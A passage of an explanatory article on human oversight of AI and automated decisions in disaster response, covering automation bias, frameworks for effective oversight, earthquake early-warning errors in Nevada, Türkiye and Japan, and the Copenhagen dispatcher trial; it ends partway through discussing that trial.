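# Human oversight of AI decisions in time-critical disaster response

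## Human oversight of AI decisions and the time a disaster leaves for it

Human oversight of an automated system means that people monitor it and have the knowledge and power to change, correct or stop what it does. In disaster response, software now helps decide when to issue warnings, which emergency calls to prioritize, which buildings to search and who receives aid. The people overseeing it may have anywhere from seconds to days to check its output.

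When an AI system detects a possible fire, the fire service can act on the alert or wait for a person to report smoke. *While families sleep, AI helps firefighters spot the first signs of danger* (2026), published by the Lebanese news site Ya Libnan, relays an account of one such case from the University of California San Diego. At 5:19 a.m. on September 11, 2023, an AI system detected a possible fire near Grass Valley, California, and alerted firefighters. The system belongs to a partnership that includes the university's ALERTCalifornia program and the state fire agency, CAL FIRE. Crews were already there when the first 911 call came at 6:01, and they kept the burned area below a quarter of an acre. Waiting for a call would have delayed the response by up to 42 minutes. If the detection had been false, sending a crew would have meant a wasted trip and left that crew unavailable where it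 might have been needed.

### Where automation enters disaster response

Warnings are the best-known use of AI in disaster response. *How Google AI is reshaping global crisis resilience* (Matias and Brandt, 2026) describes models that predict flash floods in cities up to 24 hours ahead, river floods up to seven days ahead and cyclones up to 15 days ahead. These figures come from the company that builds the models, and they measure how far ahead the forecasts reach, not how often they are right. The models use machine learning, which infers patterns from past data, whereas older software followed rules that people wrote. Wildfire agencies also use AI to sort incoming reports. *How AI is playing a growing role in wildfire response* (Falconer, 2026) quotes a US wildfire official who values it as a quick way to "separate noise from reality."

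Automation is also used in triage, the ranking of people or calls by urgency when responders cannot help everyone at once. Seattle's fire department began using AI on live 911 medical calls in 2023. FireRescue1's *Tech officer* (2026) reports that the department did so without addressing a 2019 memo that warned of bias linked to accents, disabilities and race, and that experts now want it to suspend the system until it completes a public evaluation. After the hazard has passed, models use aerial or satellite images to produce damage maps, which label damage to buildings or roads. Hundreds of companies market AI tools to emergency managers for jobs such as flood damage assessment and resource coordination, according to Bittle's *Would you trust an emergency alert written by AI?* (2026). Aid agencies can also use an algorithm to score households and list who receives help.

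Aid money is often released automatically by a much simpler method. In anticipatory action, donors plan and fund aid in advance and release it on the basis of a forecast, before the worst impact. The parties agree beforehand on a trigger, such as a forecast river level above which the money is released. This rule does not learn from data, although the forecast may come from a machine-learning model.

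The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) oversees how the EU's own institutions handle personal data. Its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) counts systems built on predefined rules as automated decision-making, along with those built on AI. The distinction still matters for oversight, because people can read a fixed rule in full and debate its threshold before the flood season. A learned model gives them much less to read, and they may discover how it handles an unusual storm only when the storm arrives.

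### In the loop, on the loop, and the decision window

A human *in the loop* must approve an automated decision before it takes effect, while a human *on the loop* watches the system act and can intervene.

The kind of human oversight that is possible depends on the decision window, the time between a system's output and the last moment at which acting on it still helps. The window is shorter than the lead time, which runs from the warning to the arrival of the hazard. If a flood is six hours away and clearing the valley takes four, officials have two hours to decide. If shaking is ten seconds away and people need most of those seconds to get under a table, there is practically no window, and a warning that waited for approval would come too late.

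A review step guards only against false alerts, which are warnings or activations with no disaster behind them, because the reviewer sees only the alerts that the system proposes. A missed event is a disaster with no warning or activation. Catching one requires someone with independent information about the hazard and the authority to act without the system.

Reviewers who have plenty of information may still not examine it carefully because of automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine's output, or on the absence of one, without enough checking. The psychological literature describes people using the output "as a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing." They do this more when the machine is more reliable, because it then makes sense to spend their time on other work. Drawing on a 2017 study of aviation by Cummings, the EDPS adds that time-critical work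 can make the bias worse. Experiments with emergency dispatchers and others working under time pressure offer evidence of how much worse. The EDPS also concludes that if an operator accepts an output mainly because a machine produced it, the decision is in effect automated, regardless of who signs it. Where operators rely heavily on recommendations, the EDPS wants organizations to treat the system as if it were running on its own.

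### What makes oversight meaningful

Laws and humanitarian guidelines often call for "meaningful" or "effective" human oversight. The EDPS distinguishes between the two. Oversight is meaningful when the person's active involvement improves the quality of the decisions, rather than being a formality or symbolic gesture. It is effective when it tangibly improves outcomes, above all by preventing or reducing harm. For example, a warning officer's oversight is meaningful if she reads every flood alert carefully and improves some of them, but it is not effective if the improved alerts arrive after the flood.

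Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, treat the words as synonyms and ask what a person needs in order to reduce risk. They name four conditions, and an overseer is effective if and only if she meets them all:

- *Causal power*: she can make a real difference to the system or its effects. A broken stop button gives her only a "pseudo-option," and so does an office that ignores her by default.
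- *Epistemic access*: she knows enough about the situation to recognize the risk and to know an action that would reduce it. She does not need perfect knowledge.
- *Self-control*: she can settle on an action and carry it through. Sleep deprivation can take this away, and so can a job so dull that attention drifts.
- *Fitting intentions*: she wants to reduce the risk, while giving due weight to the other interests involved.

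On this account, a factory worker who presses the stop button milliseconds before a robot injures a colleague has made a real decision, despite the speed. The conditions are matters of degree, and how much of each is enough depends on the setting. This makes the definition flexible, but it leaves open the hardest question for an emergency manager, which is how much knowledge is enough for a particular evacuation.

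A person can be fully in the loop and still fail to catch an AI system's error. In October 2026, after Hurricane Isaias made landfall on the Gulf Coast, a county emergency manager in Alabama used a chatbot to make a graphic of where a "sting jet" of high winds might threaten the coast. The graphic was wrong, and he published it. Laura Myers, who directs the University of Alabama's Center for Advanced Public Safety, told Bittle that the manager wanted local stakeholders to focus on the risk in their county. His intentions were therefore fitting, and nothing could be published without him, but he lacked epistemic access because he either could not see the error or did not look for it.

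Overseers can lack the right intentions even when the other conditions for oversight are met. Between 2016 and 2019, Australia's Robodebt scheme matched tax records against the incomes welfare recipients had reported and issued debt notices automatically. Staff were formally responsible for validating the notices. According to the European Data Protection Supervisor, they had the power and understanding to override them, but targets rewarded the number of notices issued, and many employees passed them through without proper review. An aid office under pressure to distribute aid quickly has better motives but a similar incentive to approve decisions without proper review.

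Time pressure mainly limits what an overseer can know and her power to intervene. Sterz and colleagues point out that a person with a few seconds to react to a warning may not learn enough to judge it, and that an override available for a split second may close before she can press the button. Disasters also bring long shifts, and Sterz and colleagues list exhaustion as a threat to the remaining conditions too. They also note that accountability can discourage overrides. An overseer who must file a report each time she overrides the system may let a bad output stand if she expects to have no good explanation.

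People seem to sense when their role is nominal. In *Don't blame me* (2026), participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable, and saw a weaker link between themselves and a drone crash, than participants who had one. These feelings are weak evidence of how well anyone performed, but they are relevant to a recurring worry in this literature that organizations will blame operators for failures they had no real chance to prevent.

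The most detailed attempt to turn such conditions into a working design came out of a 2025 seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German computer science center. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) define oversight as a deliberate human activity meant to sufficiently reduce the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. They judge it by whether harm becomes less likely and less severe. "Deliberate" means that an organization has to assign people to the role and train them. The definition expressly covers dynamic, time-critical decisions.

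A human overseer repeatedly monitors the system, assesses the risk, decides whether to intervene, and watches the effect of any intervention. Monitoring is a signal detection task in which the overseer gathers cues until she has enough evidence to act. The cues must reach her in time, and she must notice them and read them correctly. To intervene, she needs the authority and skill to act, and the action must still be feasible. Feasibility depends partly on the harm that delay or a mistaken intervention could do, which a requirement for human review alone doesn't take into account.

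Gaube and colleagues also rank three goals for oversight. The least demanding is for a person to take over when the system fails. The next is for the person to spot the system's errors and override them. The most demanding is synergy, where person and machine together do better than either alone. The researchers tried their template on hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnostics, and it helped reveal gaps in responsibility. In the hiring case, for example, two designated overseers could each have left the job to the other. Revealing such gaps does not yet show that using the template leads to fewer people being harmed.

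### Oversight before, during and after the event

People can oversee an AI system before and after an emergency as well as during it. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes oversight at design time, run time and inspection time. For a flood warning system, people at design time choose the alert threshold, test the model on past floods and decide who may stop an alert. At run time, a duty officer checks the current alert. At inspection time, an auditor reviews last season's alerts, and engineers retrain the model or change the threshold.

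The EDPS considers run time the most consequential stage, since a person can still step in before the output takes effect. A disaster shortens the time available for this. Faas and colleagues gave domain experts 20 minutes to check an AI system's grading of 82 student answers, or under 15 seconds an answer. Many tried to check every one and found the approach ineffective and frustrating. They were more positive about concentrating on borderline cases or on the kinds of mistake the AI tended to make. The study was a set of small design workshops and recorded what participants thought of their methods, so it does not show how many errors each method would catch. A reviewer with several thousand labeled rooftops to check after a disaster would also have little time for each one.

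Sending people only the doubtful cases can reduce the time pressure on them. Sterz and colleagues describe a technique called conformal prediction, in which the machine returns a set of possible answers that contains the right one with at least a chosen probability. The system proceeds alone if the set holds a single answer, and a person chooses if it holds several. On certain tasks this made joint decisions more accurate. The EDPS is wary of relying on such handovers because automated systems are often poor at detecting cases they can't handle reliably. A model may, for example, misjudge an unprecedented storm with high confidence. The EDPS also recommends having a second person check critical decisions. It thinks this can suit fast-paced work if both people judge independently at the same time, since the second reviewer then adds no delay by waiting for the first.

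When there is too little time for any of this, oversight has to move to the other stages. Gaube and colleagues accept that real-time oversight may be infeasible for some systems, chiefly those in which many AI components interact, and suggest setting guardrails before deployment. The same reasoning applies to an alert that must go out within seconds. By the time an auditor finds an error in a sample of past decisions, somebody may already have gone without help, and people whose cases fall outside the sample may never learn that there was an error. A check made months earlier may or may not satisfy a law that requires oversight *during use*.

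### When a review step is worth its delay

A simple calculation makes the trade explicit. It is an illustration devised for this purpose and does not come from the literature. Suppose that a system issues an alert and that a person could review it first. Let

- *q* be the chance that the alert is wrong,
- *r* the chance that the reviewer catches a wrong alert,
- *s* the chance that the reviewer blocks a right one,
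- *F* the cost of a false alert,
- *L* the loss that a timely alert averts, and
- *l* the part of *L* that the delay forfeits.

Review gains something when the alert is wrong and the reviewer catches it, so its expected benefit is *q·r·F*. It loses something whenever the alert is right. With chance *s* the reviewer blocks the alert and the whole of *L* is gone; otherwise the alert goes out late and *l* is gone. Review therefore helps when

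**q·r·F > (1 − q)·[s·L + (1 − s)·l]**

In a hypothetical case, a system is wrong one time in ten (*q* = 0.1), and a good reviewer catches 80 percent of wrong alerts (*r* = 0.8) and blocks 5 percent of correct ones (*s* = 0.05). A timely correct alert prevents 10 units of loss, and the delay for review forfeits 2 of them. The right side is 0.9 × (0.5 + 1.9) = 2.16 and the left side is 0.08 × *F*, so review is worthwhile only if *F* exceeds 27, which means a false alert does more than 2.7 times as much harm as a timely correct one prevents. That much harm seems unlikely from a false message telling people to take cover, but more plausible from an unnecessary hospital evacuation or a mistaken payout by an aid fund that can pay only once a season.

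Changing one assumption at a time moves the answer a long way:

| Change to the example | Review pays if *F* exceeds |
|---|---|
| None | 27 |
| Delay costs nothing (*l* = 0) | 5.6 |
| Delay uses up the whole window (*l* = 10) | 112.5 |
| Reviewer never errs (*r* = 1, *s* = 0) | 18 |
| Reviewer catches one wrong alert in five (*r* = 0.2) | 108 |
| Half of all alerts are wrong (*q* = 0.5) | 3 |
| One alert in a hundred is wrong (*q* = 0.01) | 297 |

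Even with a flawless reviewer, review is justified only if *F* is above 18, because the delay does some harm every time the alert is right. Eliminating the delay would strengthen the case for review more than perfecting the reviewer would. A more accurate machine weakens the case because it leaves fewer errors to catch and because automation bias makes the reviewer less likely to catch them. Sending reviewers only the doubtful alerts strengthens it by raising *q* among the alerts they see.

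With a person on the loop, the alert goes out at once, so *l* no longer applies, but canceling a false alert recovers only part of *F* because some people will already be on the road. If cancellation recovers half of *F*, and a mistaken cancellation loses all of *L*, this oversight does more good than harm once *F* exceeds about 11.

Few organizations could give values for *q*, *r* and *s* for their own systems. The error rate *q* is the easiest to find, at least for warnings, because people can see whether the flood came. For a damage map or an aid list, somebody has to go and check. The reviewer's rates *r* and *s* are much harder to find, and Gaube and colleagues list how to evaluate oversight among the field's open questions. Audits tend to report how often reviewers agree with the system. The EDPS cites an external audit of Viogén, a Spanish system for assessing the risk of domestic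 violence, which found that police officers followed its recommendations in 95 percent of cases. We can't tell from that rate whether the officers reviewed the recommendations well. If one output in ten were wrong, an officer could reach 95 percent agreement by catching half of the errors and never overriding a correct result, or by catching none and overriding one correct result in eighteen.

*F* depends partly on trust, since people who evacuate for a false alarm may stay put at the next alert, and that harm appears only then. *L* and *l* depend on what would have happened otherwise. The clock times at Grass Valley are known to the minute, but Ya Libnan concedes that nobody can know what the fire would have become without the early warning, so nobody can say how much harm 42 minutes of waiting would have done.

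## Earthquake alerts sent with no human check

Earthquake early warning leaves so little time for a decision that operators have the systems send alerts without human involvement. The systems detect an earthquake that has already begun, rather than predicting one, and alert people whom the strong shaking has not yet reached.

### How an alert gets ahead of the shaking

An earthquake sends out fast, weak P-waves and slower, stronger S-waves, which do most of the damage. Electronic signals travel much faster than both, so a sensor near the source can provide a warning for a city farther away. The process has five steps:

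1. Sensors near the source pick up the P-waves. ShakeAlert, the public system for California, Oregon and Washington, uses seismometers. Google's Android Earthquake Alerts uses the motion sensors in stationary phones.
2. Software compares readings from several sensors to confirm that an earthquake is under way. It then estimates the location and the magnitude, which is the earthquake's size at the source.
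3. From these estimates it predicts the intensity, or strength of shaking, at each place. Intensity generally falls with distance.
4. Phones receive an alert wherever the predicted intensity passes a threshold that the operator chose in advance.
5. As more readings arrive, the software revises the magnitude and may alert a wider area.

Suppose that someone lives 50 km from the source. S-waves travel at about 3.5 km per second, so they arrive after some 14 seconds. If detection takes 5 seconds, 9 remain. A seismologist who took 10 seconds to approve the alert would use up all of the warning. The same arithmetic gives these warning times at other distances:

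| Distance from source | Strong waves arrive after | Warning with no review | Warning after a 10-second review | Warning after a 30-second review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 km | 7 s | 2 s | None | None |
| 50 km | 14 s | 9 s | None | None |
| 100 km | 29 s | 24 s | 14 s | None |
| 150 km | 43 s | 38 s | 28 s | 8 s |

A 10-second review would leave everyone within about 52 km of the earthquake without a warning, and these people usually face the worst shaking. Under the review-step formula, the delay removes almost all of the alert's value to them.

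The first alert can take longer than five seconds. In December 2024, a real magnitude-5.7 earthquake struck east of Carson City, Nevada. ShakeAlert sent its first message 16.3 seconds after the earthquake began, according to the *Post-ShakeAlert Message Summary* (2024) from the US Geological Survey (USGS), the federal agency that runs the system. At 3.5 km per second, the S-waves would by then have been less than two seconds from Carson City, which was 63 km from the earthquake.

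Software can also wait for more data, and even a second or two can matter. In August 2026 a private laboratory in Chengdu, China, alerted its users to a magnitude-7.7 earthquake in Sichuan that was really a 4.7. Global Times' *False alarm* (2026) reports that the laboratory estimated the magnitude at 7.7 five seconds after the earthquake began, 6.4 a second later and 3.7 a second after that. Waiting two more seconds would have prevented the panic, but in a real magnitude-7.7 earthquake it would have widened the zone that gets no warning by about 7 km in every direction. Waiting can also reveal that a first estimate was too low, because a large fault may still be rupturing when the software makes it.

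### The Nevada earthquake that did not happen

Shortly after 8 a.m. on December 4, 2025, ShakeAlert issued an alert for a magnitude-5.9 earthquake near Dayton, Nevada, when no earthquake had occurred. Phones as far as the San Francisco Bay Area, about 180 miles away, received the instruction to "DROP! COVER! HOLD ON," according to KSL's *USGS says Nevada quake report was false, blaming automatic system's error*.

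The USGS explained the false alert six weeks later in *New details about the ShakeAlert System False Alert Delivery* (2026). Software at a processing center had misread data from five seismometers near the California-Nevada border as a single earthquake. Three of the stations produced false readings because communications between Reno and the processing centers had malfunctioned. The fourth had a faulty seismometer, and the fifth, in an urban area, had picked up local noise. Urban stations often pick up noise, but the signal is rarely large enough to matter. ShakeAlert's software has safeguards against such signals, but the agency conceded that they "proved insufficient."

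Scientists who work with the network had already described part of the fault to the *New York Times* (Graff, 2025, *After False Earthquake Alert, Lawmakers Demand Answers on How It Was Sent*). Christie Rowe, director of the Nevada Seismological Laboratory, pointed to a faulty power system at one station. Angie Lux of the Berkeley Seismology Lab said the alert system should have discarded the bad data.

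A human reviewer would have had almost no chance of catching the error. The USGS's automatic *Post-ShakeAlert Message Summary* (2025) lists about seven seconds of warning for Carson City before the predicted S-waves. The best evidence against the alert was that police and other agencies near the supposed epicenter felt no shaking, which they could know only after it was due to arrive.

Staff on the loop canceled the alert, deleted the event from the agency's website and posted a statement that no earthquake had occurred. This helped emergency managers and anyone still wondering what to do, but it could hardly have prevented people's first reactions, because even in the Bay Area the waves were predicted to arrive in only about 80 seconds.

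ShakeAlert had a good record until then. The Washington Times (2025) reports that the system had sent more than 170 alerts since 2019 and that this was the first false one, a rate below 1 percent. Robert de Groot, who leads ShakeAlert's operations team, told KQED that it was the first "through and through" false alert, but that earlier alerts for real earthquakes had sometimes reached more people than they should have. The count also leaves out a 2023 error in which MyShake, an app that delivers the alerts, woke users at 3:19 a.m. with a test sent seven hours early because of a time-zone mix-up.

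De Groot also told reporters that "nobody dropped the ball." That seems fair to the staff on duty, who had nothing to approve. The claim is less convincing for the preceding months, when people maintained the stations and decided which signals the software would reject.

Within a week, five California Democrats in Congress (Mullin, Swalwell and colleagues, 2025) wrote to the agency's director about those decisions. They asked why several stations had reported shaking, what safeguards the agency had for checking unusual readings and whether it would add more, how it was working with local emergency managers, and what criteria it uses to decide when to send an alert. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, linked the error to federal funding cuts and layoffs, while the Interior Department called the cause "purely technical." The published evidence does not settle that dispute. A failed power supply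 is a technical fault, but poor maintenance could have caused it.

In January the agency said that engineers were working on changes to how the software recognizes and processes false triggers, while keeping detection very fast. It described the analysis as preliminary, and no final report appears to have followed. The operators had temporarily disconnected some Nevada stations, which removed a source of false signals but also reduced the network's ability to detect real earthquakes there.

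The system has since alerted more than a million people to a real earthquake, a magnitude-5.6 event in Mendocino County on June 24, 2026, according to CBS News' *Northern California 5.6 magnitude earthquake prompts ShakeAlerts for over 1 million people* (2026). This is reassuring evidence that the system can detect earthquakes, but it doesn't test whether the software would now reject five bad signals arriving together.

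### The missed alerts in Türkiye

Google's system made a far more serious error in the other direction when a magnitude-7.8 earthquake struck southeastern Türkiye at 4:17 a.m. on February 6, 2023. The system estimated the magnitude at between 4.5 and 4.9. Because the magnitude scale is logarithmic, an earthquake of 7.8 releases roughly 20,000 times as much energy as one of 4.9.

Android phones can receive two levels of alert. "Take Action," for moderate or stronger shaking, fills the screen and sounds a loud alarm even if the phone is on Do Not Disturb. "Be Aware," for weak or light shaking, is an ordinary notification. The software wrongly estimated that the earthquake was small, so it predicted strong shaking over only a tiny area. The BBC's *Google failed to warn 10 million of Turkey earthquake severity* reports that 469 Take Action alerts went out, although ten million people within 98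 miles of the epicenter could have received one, with up to 35 seconds of warning. Half a million people got the Be Aware alert, which would not have woken someone whose phone was silenced for the night.

More than 55,000 people died in that earthquake and a second large one later the same day. We can't tell how many of them an alert would have saved. The 35 seconds were a maximum, and people close to the fault would have had much less. Many of the dead were asleep in buildings that collapsed, and a few seconds are not enough to get out of an apartment block. But almost nobody got even a few seconds of warning, which would have let some people take cover or move away from a window.

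The software also underestimated the second earthquake, and Google's system sent 8,158 Take Action alerts and just under four million lower-level alerts. Human oversight had a better chance of helping this time. Nobody could have corrected the first estimate in time, but hours passed before the second earthquake, and by then anyone who compared that estimate with the seismologists' figure could have seen that it was badly wrong. Changing the algorithm that quickly might have been reckless. Cruder measures would have been easier to consider, such as temporarily lowering the threshold for Take Action alerts in that region, though this would have caused more false alarms for people already living through aftershocks.

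Google's researchers later revised the algorithm and ran the first earthquake through it again. The simulation produced 10 million Take Action alerts and 67 million Be Aware alerts. This is good evidence that the phones had recorded enough data to recognize a very large earthquake, and that the problem was how the software used it. It is weaker evidence of how the revised algorithm would perform in the next large earthquake, because the researchers already knew the size of this one when they made the changes.

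The public waited more than two years for this information. In 2023, BBC reporters spent months looking for people in the affected towns who had received a Take Action alert before the first earthquake, and found none. Google told them at the time that the system had "performed well." *Global earthquake detection and warning using Android phones* (Stogaitis, Cho and colleagues, 2025), published in *Science* in July 2025, described the system's record and attributed the failure to limits in the detection algorithms. Elizabeth Reddy, an assistant professor at the Colorado School of Mines, told the BBC she was "really frustrated that it took so long."

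Google says in its defense that the algorithms in every early warning system are hard to tune for very large earthquakes, and that its own system supplements national ones. The first point is true, but it is also a reason to publish a failure quickly, since other operators face the same problem. The second is a weak defense in countries that have no national system.

### What the Marmara study measured

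On April 23, 2025, a magnitude-6.2 earthquake struck the Sea of Marmara, west of Istanbul. *Performance and User Response of Android's Smartphone-Based Alerts* (Mousavi, Robertson and colleagues, 2026) reports that the revised system detected it in 5.31 seconds and alerted more than 16 million users. The paper puts the true-positive rate at 90 percent and precision, the share of alerts that were justified, at 99 percent.

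The researchers divided the region into squares about 20 km across and counted the people living where shaking was at least weak. For 90 percent of them, some 36 million people, a Be Aware alert covered the area before the S-waves arrived. A person there with a connected Android phone could have received the alert in time, but the figure doesn't show how many people did. The median warning was 56 seconds, which was long because many of these people lived far from the earthquake, where the shaking was slight.

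The results for stronger shaking were very different. About 8 million people lived where the shaking was at least moderate, which should trigger the louder Take Action alert. That alert covered only 1 percent of them and arrived 7 to 18 seconds after the shaking. Most of the 8 million had already received the quieter alert. The software's magnitude estimate started at 4.83 and peaked at 6.04. This was slightly too low and left the Take Action zone mostly offshore.

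This earthquake struck at 12:49 p.m. Mousavi and colleagues acknowledge that at night the quieter notifications would largely have failed to wake people, and that judging the system mainly by them "obscures critical performance gaps." They also describe a magnitude of 6.2 as a relative sweet spot because it is large enough to trigger widespread alerts but below the range in which rapid estimates tend to level off too early. The study therefore provides little evidence on what people in Türkiye most need to know, which is whether the system would now recognize another magnitude 7.8 earthquake.

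Google had presented the event more favorably a year earlier. *Android Earthquake Alerts* (Stogaitis, 2025), a post on the company's research blog, reported that people who experienced moderate to strong shaking had between a few seconds and 20 seconds of warning. This is consistent with the later study only if the Be Aware alerts count as the warning. The post also reported that the system sent its first alert 8.0 seconds after the earthquake started and 11 million alerts in total, and that the median error of its first magnitude estimate had fallen from 0.50 to 0.25 over three years. The median is a poor guide to errors like the one in 2023, which was about 3, because small and moderate earthquakes vastly outnumber great ones.

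Users' reports were also less favorable than the 90 percent figure. Of the 67,056 people who answered a survey attached to the alert, about half said it came before the shaking, 27 percent during it and 23 percent afterward. Within 50 km of the epicenter, most said during or after. The respondents chose to answer and may have misjudged the timing, so the survey doesn't measure the system's performance, but its results are consistent with the table above, where people closest to the epicenter get the least warning.

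About 21 percent of the actions reported in the survey were to drop, cover and hold on, and 25 percent were to share the alert with others. Late alerts damaged trust the most. People who felt no shaking were more likely than others to say they would trust the next alert less, though they did not rate the alert as less helpful.

### Which error costs more, and which one people see

| | ShakeAlert, December 2025 | Android alerts, February 2023 |
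|---|---|---|
| System's estimate | Magnitude 5.9 | Magnitude 4.5 to 4.9 |
| Reality | No earthquake | Magnitude 7.8 |
| Main cost | Alarm, confusion and some lost trust | About 10 million people without a top-level alert |
| Who could see the error | Everyone who got the alert and felt nothing | Google, from its own records |
| Time to a public explanation | 40 days | More than two years |

A missed alert can do far more harm than a false one. People who get a false alert may spend a minute under a table, whereas those who get no warning may be asleep or standing beside a bookcase when the shaking starts. False alerts still carry some physical risk, since people can hurt themselves in a rush. At least 359 people in Istanbul were injured during the Marmara earthquake, mostly through panic, although nobody has shown whether the alerts increased or reduced these injuries.

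The error in Nevada was easier to notice than the one in Türkiye. Everybody who received the Nevada alert could tell within a minute or two that something was wrong, and members of Congress were writing letters within a week. Survivors in Türkiye had no way to know that a louder alert should have reached them. They might have assumed that they were too close to the source, or that their phones had lost their connection. Only Google had the logs, so the BBC could establish only that it had found nobody who received the alert.

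If operators face public anger over false alerts but silence over missed ones, they will be tempted to demand more evidence before alerting, even when a missed alert would do more harm. Outside reviewers therefore have to look for missed and late alerts, because nobody will complain about them unprompted.

### Oversight before and after the alert

People can still test the software before it goes live and after every change. Tests can miss errors, as happened in Japan on October 16, 2026, when the Japan Meteorological Agency warned of a magnitude-9.9 earthquake and the strongest possible shaking across a wide area from northern to central Japan. Xinhua's *Japan weather agency apologizes for mistakenly issuing "9.9-magnitude" earthquake warning* (2026) reports that the real event was a magnitude-6.9 earthquake deep under Russia's Kamchatka Peninsula, and that the strongest shaking in Japan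 was intensity 1 on a scale that goes up to 7.

Programmers added a safeguard in 2020 that rejects data from stations more than 700 km from the epicenter. They mistakenly left it out of a 2022 update, according to ta3's *Japonsko vystrašilo varovanie pred extrémnym zemetrasením* (2026), citing the agency. News On Japan's *Japan Meteorological Agency Fixes System After False M9.9 Earthquake Alert* describes a second defect, which let the software use different epicenters to calculate magnitude and intensity. Replaying recordings of distant earthquakes after the 2022 update might have exposed the missing safeguard four years earlier. Google could run an equivalent test by replaying the few very large earthquakes on record, and ShakeAlert could do so by feeding in data from several broken stations at once.

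In June, four months before the false warning, the system mistook a magnitude-8.2 earthquake near the Philippines for one of 5.4 in northeastern Japan. The Japan Meteorological Agency disclosed the error the same day in a notice, *配信資料に関するお知らせ* (2026). The error produced only a lower-level forecast, not a public warning, and the agency promised to study better ways of identifying distant earthquakes. It isn't clear that the same defect caused the later false warning, but the agency had already found and published a relevant problem, and disclosure alone was not enough to get it fixed in time.

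People also set alert thresholds in advance. ShakeAlert sends wireless emergency alerts, which reach phones without an app, only if the estimated magnitude is at least 5.0, and only where it predicts at least light shaking. Its app has a lower threshold. ABC7 San Francisco's *Why Bay Area residents received alerts for Mendocino quake* (2026) attributes the alerts that puzzled people in Oakland and Berkeley that June to the app's minimum of "weak" shaking. A low threshold annoys some people who feel nothing, but it can still trigger an alert when the first estimate is too low. The Marmara results suggest that Google should consider a lower threshold for its louder alert, at least at night.

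Once an alert has gone out without a human check, the only thing people can still do in real time is cancel it. Like a review step, cancelling doesn't help when the system fails to send an alert. The Japan Meteorological Agency withdrew its warning after eight minutes. The warning had already disrupted train services, but withdrawing it let operators start to recover.

Outsiders can use published records to judge how well the alerts perform. ShakeAlert posts a summary after its messages, and people review the summaries for earthquakes of magnitude 4.0 or more, according to the USGS's *Post ShakeAlert Message Summaries*. Japan goes further in some respects. The Japan Meteorological Agency's *緊急地震速報の提供状況* (2025), a monthly table, compares predicted and actual shaking for each public warning. It also gives the time from detection to warning, which was 16.0 and 6.1 seconds for the two warnings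 in November 2025. The agency also explains errors that never reached the public's phones as warnings. In August 2025 it briefly overestimated a magnitude-4.6 earthquake at 6.4. Its *令和７年８月18日08時33分の遠州灘の地震における緊急地震速報の処理について* (2025) traces the error to two seabed stations, which the agency took out of use for a week while it corrected their settings.

Google has published a lot as well, including the unfavorable Take Action results from Marmara. But its employees wrote most of that study, the company paid for it, and the phone records behind it are proprietary. Google cites users' privacy, a real concern with location data. It could still publish a table like Japan's for every large earthquake, with the estimated magnitude, the number of alerts at each level and how many arrived in time, without revealing anything about an individual phone.

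Few people can make the operator of an alert system disclose how it performs. Congress can question the USGS because it is a publicly funded agency. That oversight also protects Android users in California, Oregon and Washington, whose phones deliver alerts from the agency's ShakeAlert system. Elsewhere, in 98 countries by its own count, Google decides what to detect, when to alert and what to disclose. Governments could make regular performance reports a condition of the service, but a country without its own network has little bargaining power, because its people would lose their only warning if Google withdrew. Harold Tobin, who directs the Pacific Northwest Seismic Network, worries that some governments may not build a network at all because Google already provides alerts. So far the pressure on the company has come largely from journalists and researchers, who cannot compel it to answer.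 The BBC asked how the system had performed in the 2025 Myanmar earthquake but had received no answer when it published its report.

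## Emergency-call triage and other tests of people working with AI against the clock

An emergency call leaves more time for human judgment than an earthquake alert. A dispatcher usually has a minute or two to work out what is wrong, and software that listens in can give an assessment while the caller is still talking. Dispatch centers also handle enough calls for randomized trials, which would be very hard to run during an earthquake. Much of the best evidence on people working with AI under time pressure therefore comes from ordinary emergencies and laboratory tasks, and applying it to disasters takes some care.

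Someone who works with AI can follow a wrong output, ignore a right one, or fail to look for a problem because the software has not flagged it. In a trial in Copenhagen, dispatchers took little notice of software that detected more cardiac arrests than they did, which is the opposite of automation bias.

### The Copenhagen trial

Early CPR from a bystander can greatly improve someone's chance of surviving a cardiac arrest, but the dispatcher has to recognize the arrest before she can talk the caller through CPR. In *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest*, Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues (2021) tested whether software could help dispatchers recognize it. The dispatchers were nurses and paramedics at Copenhagen's emergency medical service. The software transcribed each call and recalculated the probability of cardiac arrest every second.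 If the probability passed a set threshold, a conspicuous alert could appear on the dispatcher's main screen. She could ignore the alert, but if she accepted it, under the protocol she was to send an ambulance and a physician-staffed vehicle immediately.

Between September 2018 and December 2019 the software processed 169,049 calls. Its servers were too small for the load, so it missed a quarter of incoming calls. It flagged 5,847 calls as possible arrests, and the researchers randomized 5,242 of them. Dispatchers saw the alert in 2,581 calls, while in the other 2,661 the software recorded the alert without showing it. The researchers then excluded the calls that Denmark's cardiac arrest registry did not confirm as arrests, and some others, such as those where CPR had begun before the call. This left 654 arrests.

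| | Alert shown | Alert hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed arrests | 318 | 336 |
| Dispatcher recognized the arrest | 296 (93.1%) | 304 (90.5%) |
| Average time to recognition | 1.7 minutes | 1.7 minutes |
| Dispatcher began CPR instructions | 206 (64.8%) | 208 (61.9%) |

None of these differences was statistically significant. The counts are compatible with any change in recognition from a fall of about 2 percentage points to a rise of about 7, so the trial did not show that the alerts were useless.

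Across all the calls it processed, the software on its own detected 85.0 percent of 1,110 confirmed cardiac arrests, compared with 77.5 percent for the dispatchers. In the calls where dispatchers saw an alert, it appeared about 20 seconds before they recognized the arrest themselves. But only 17.8 percent of the calls the software flagged were cardiac arrests, while the dispatchers were right in 55.8 percent of the calls they judged to be arrests.

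### Why a good detector helped so little

The trial's design left little room for the alerts to improve recognition. It included only calls that triggered an alert, and dispatchers who never saw the alert still recognized 90.5 percent of the cardiac arrests in those calls. Following every alert could have added at most 9.5 percentage points, but the researchers had chosen their sample size to detect a difference of 10, so the trial could easily have missed a smaller benefit.

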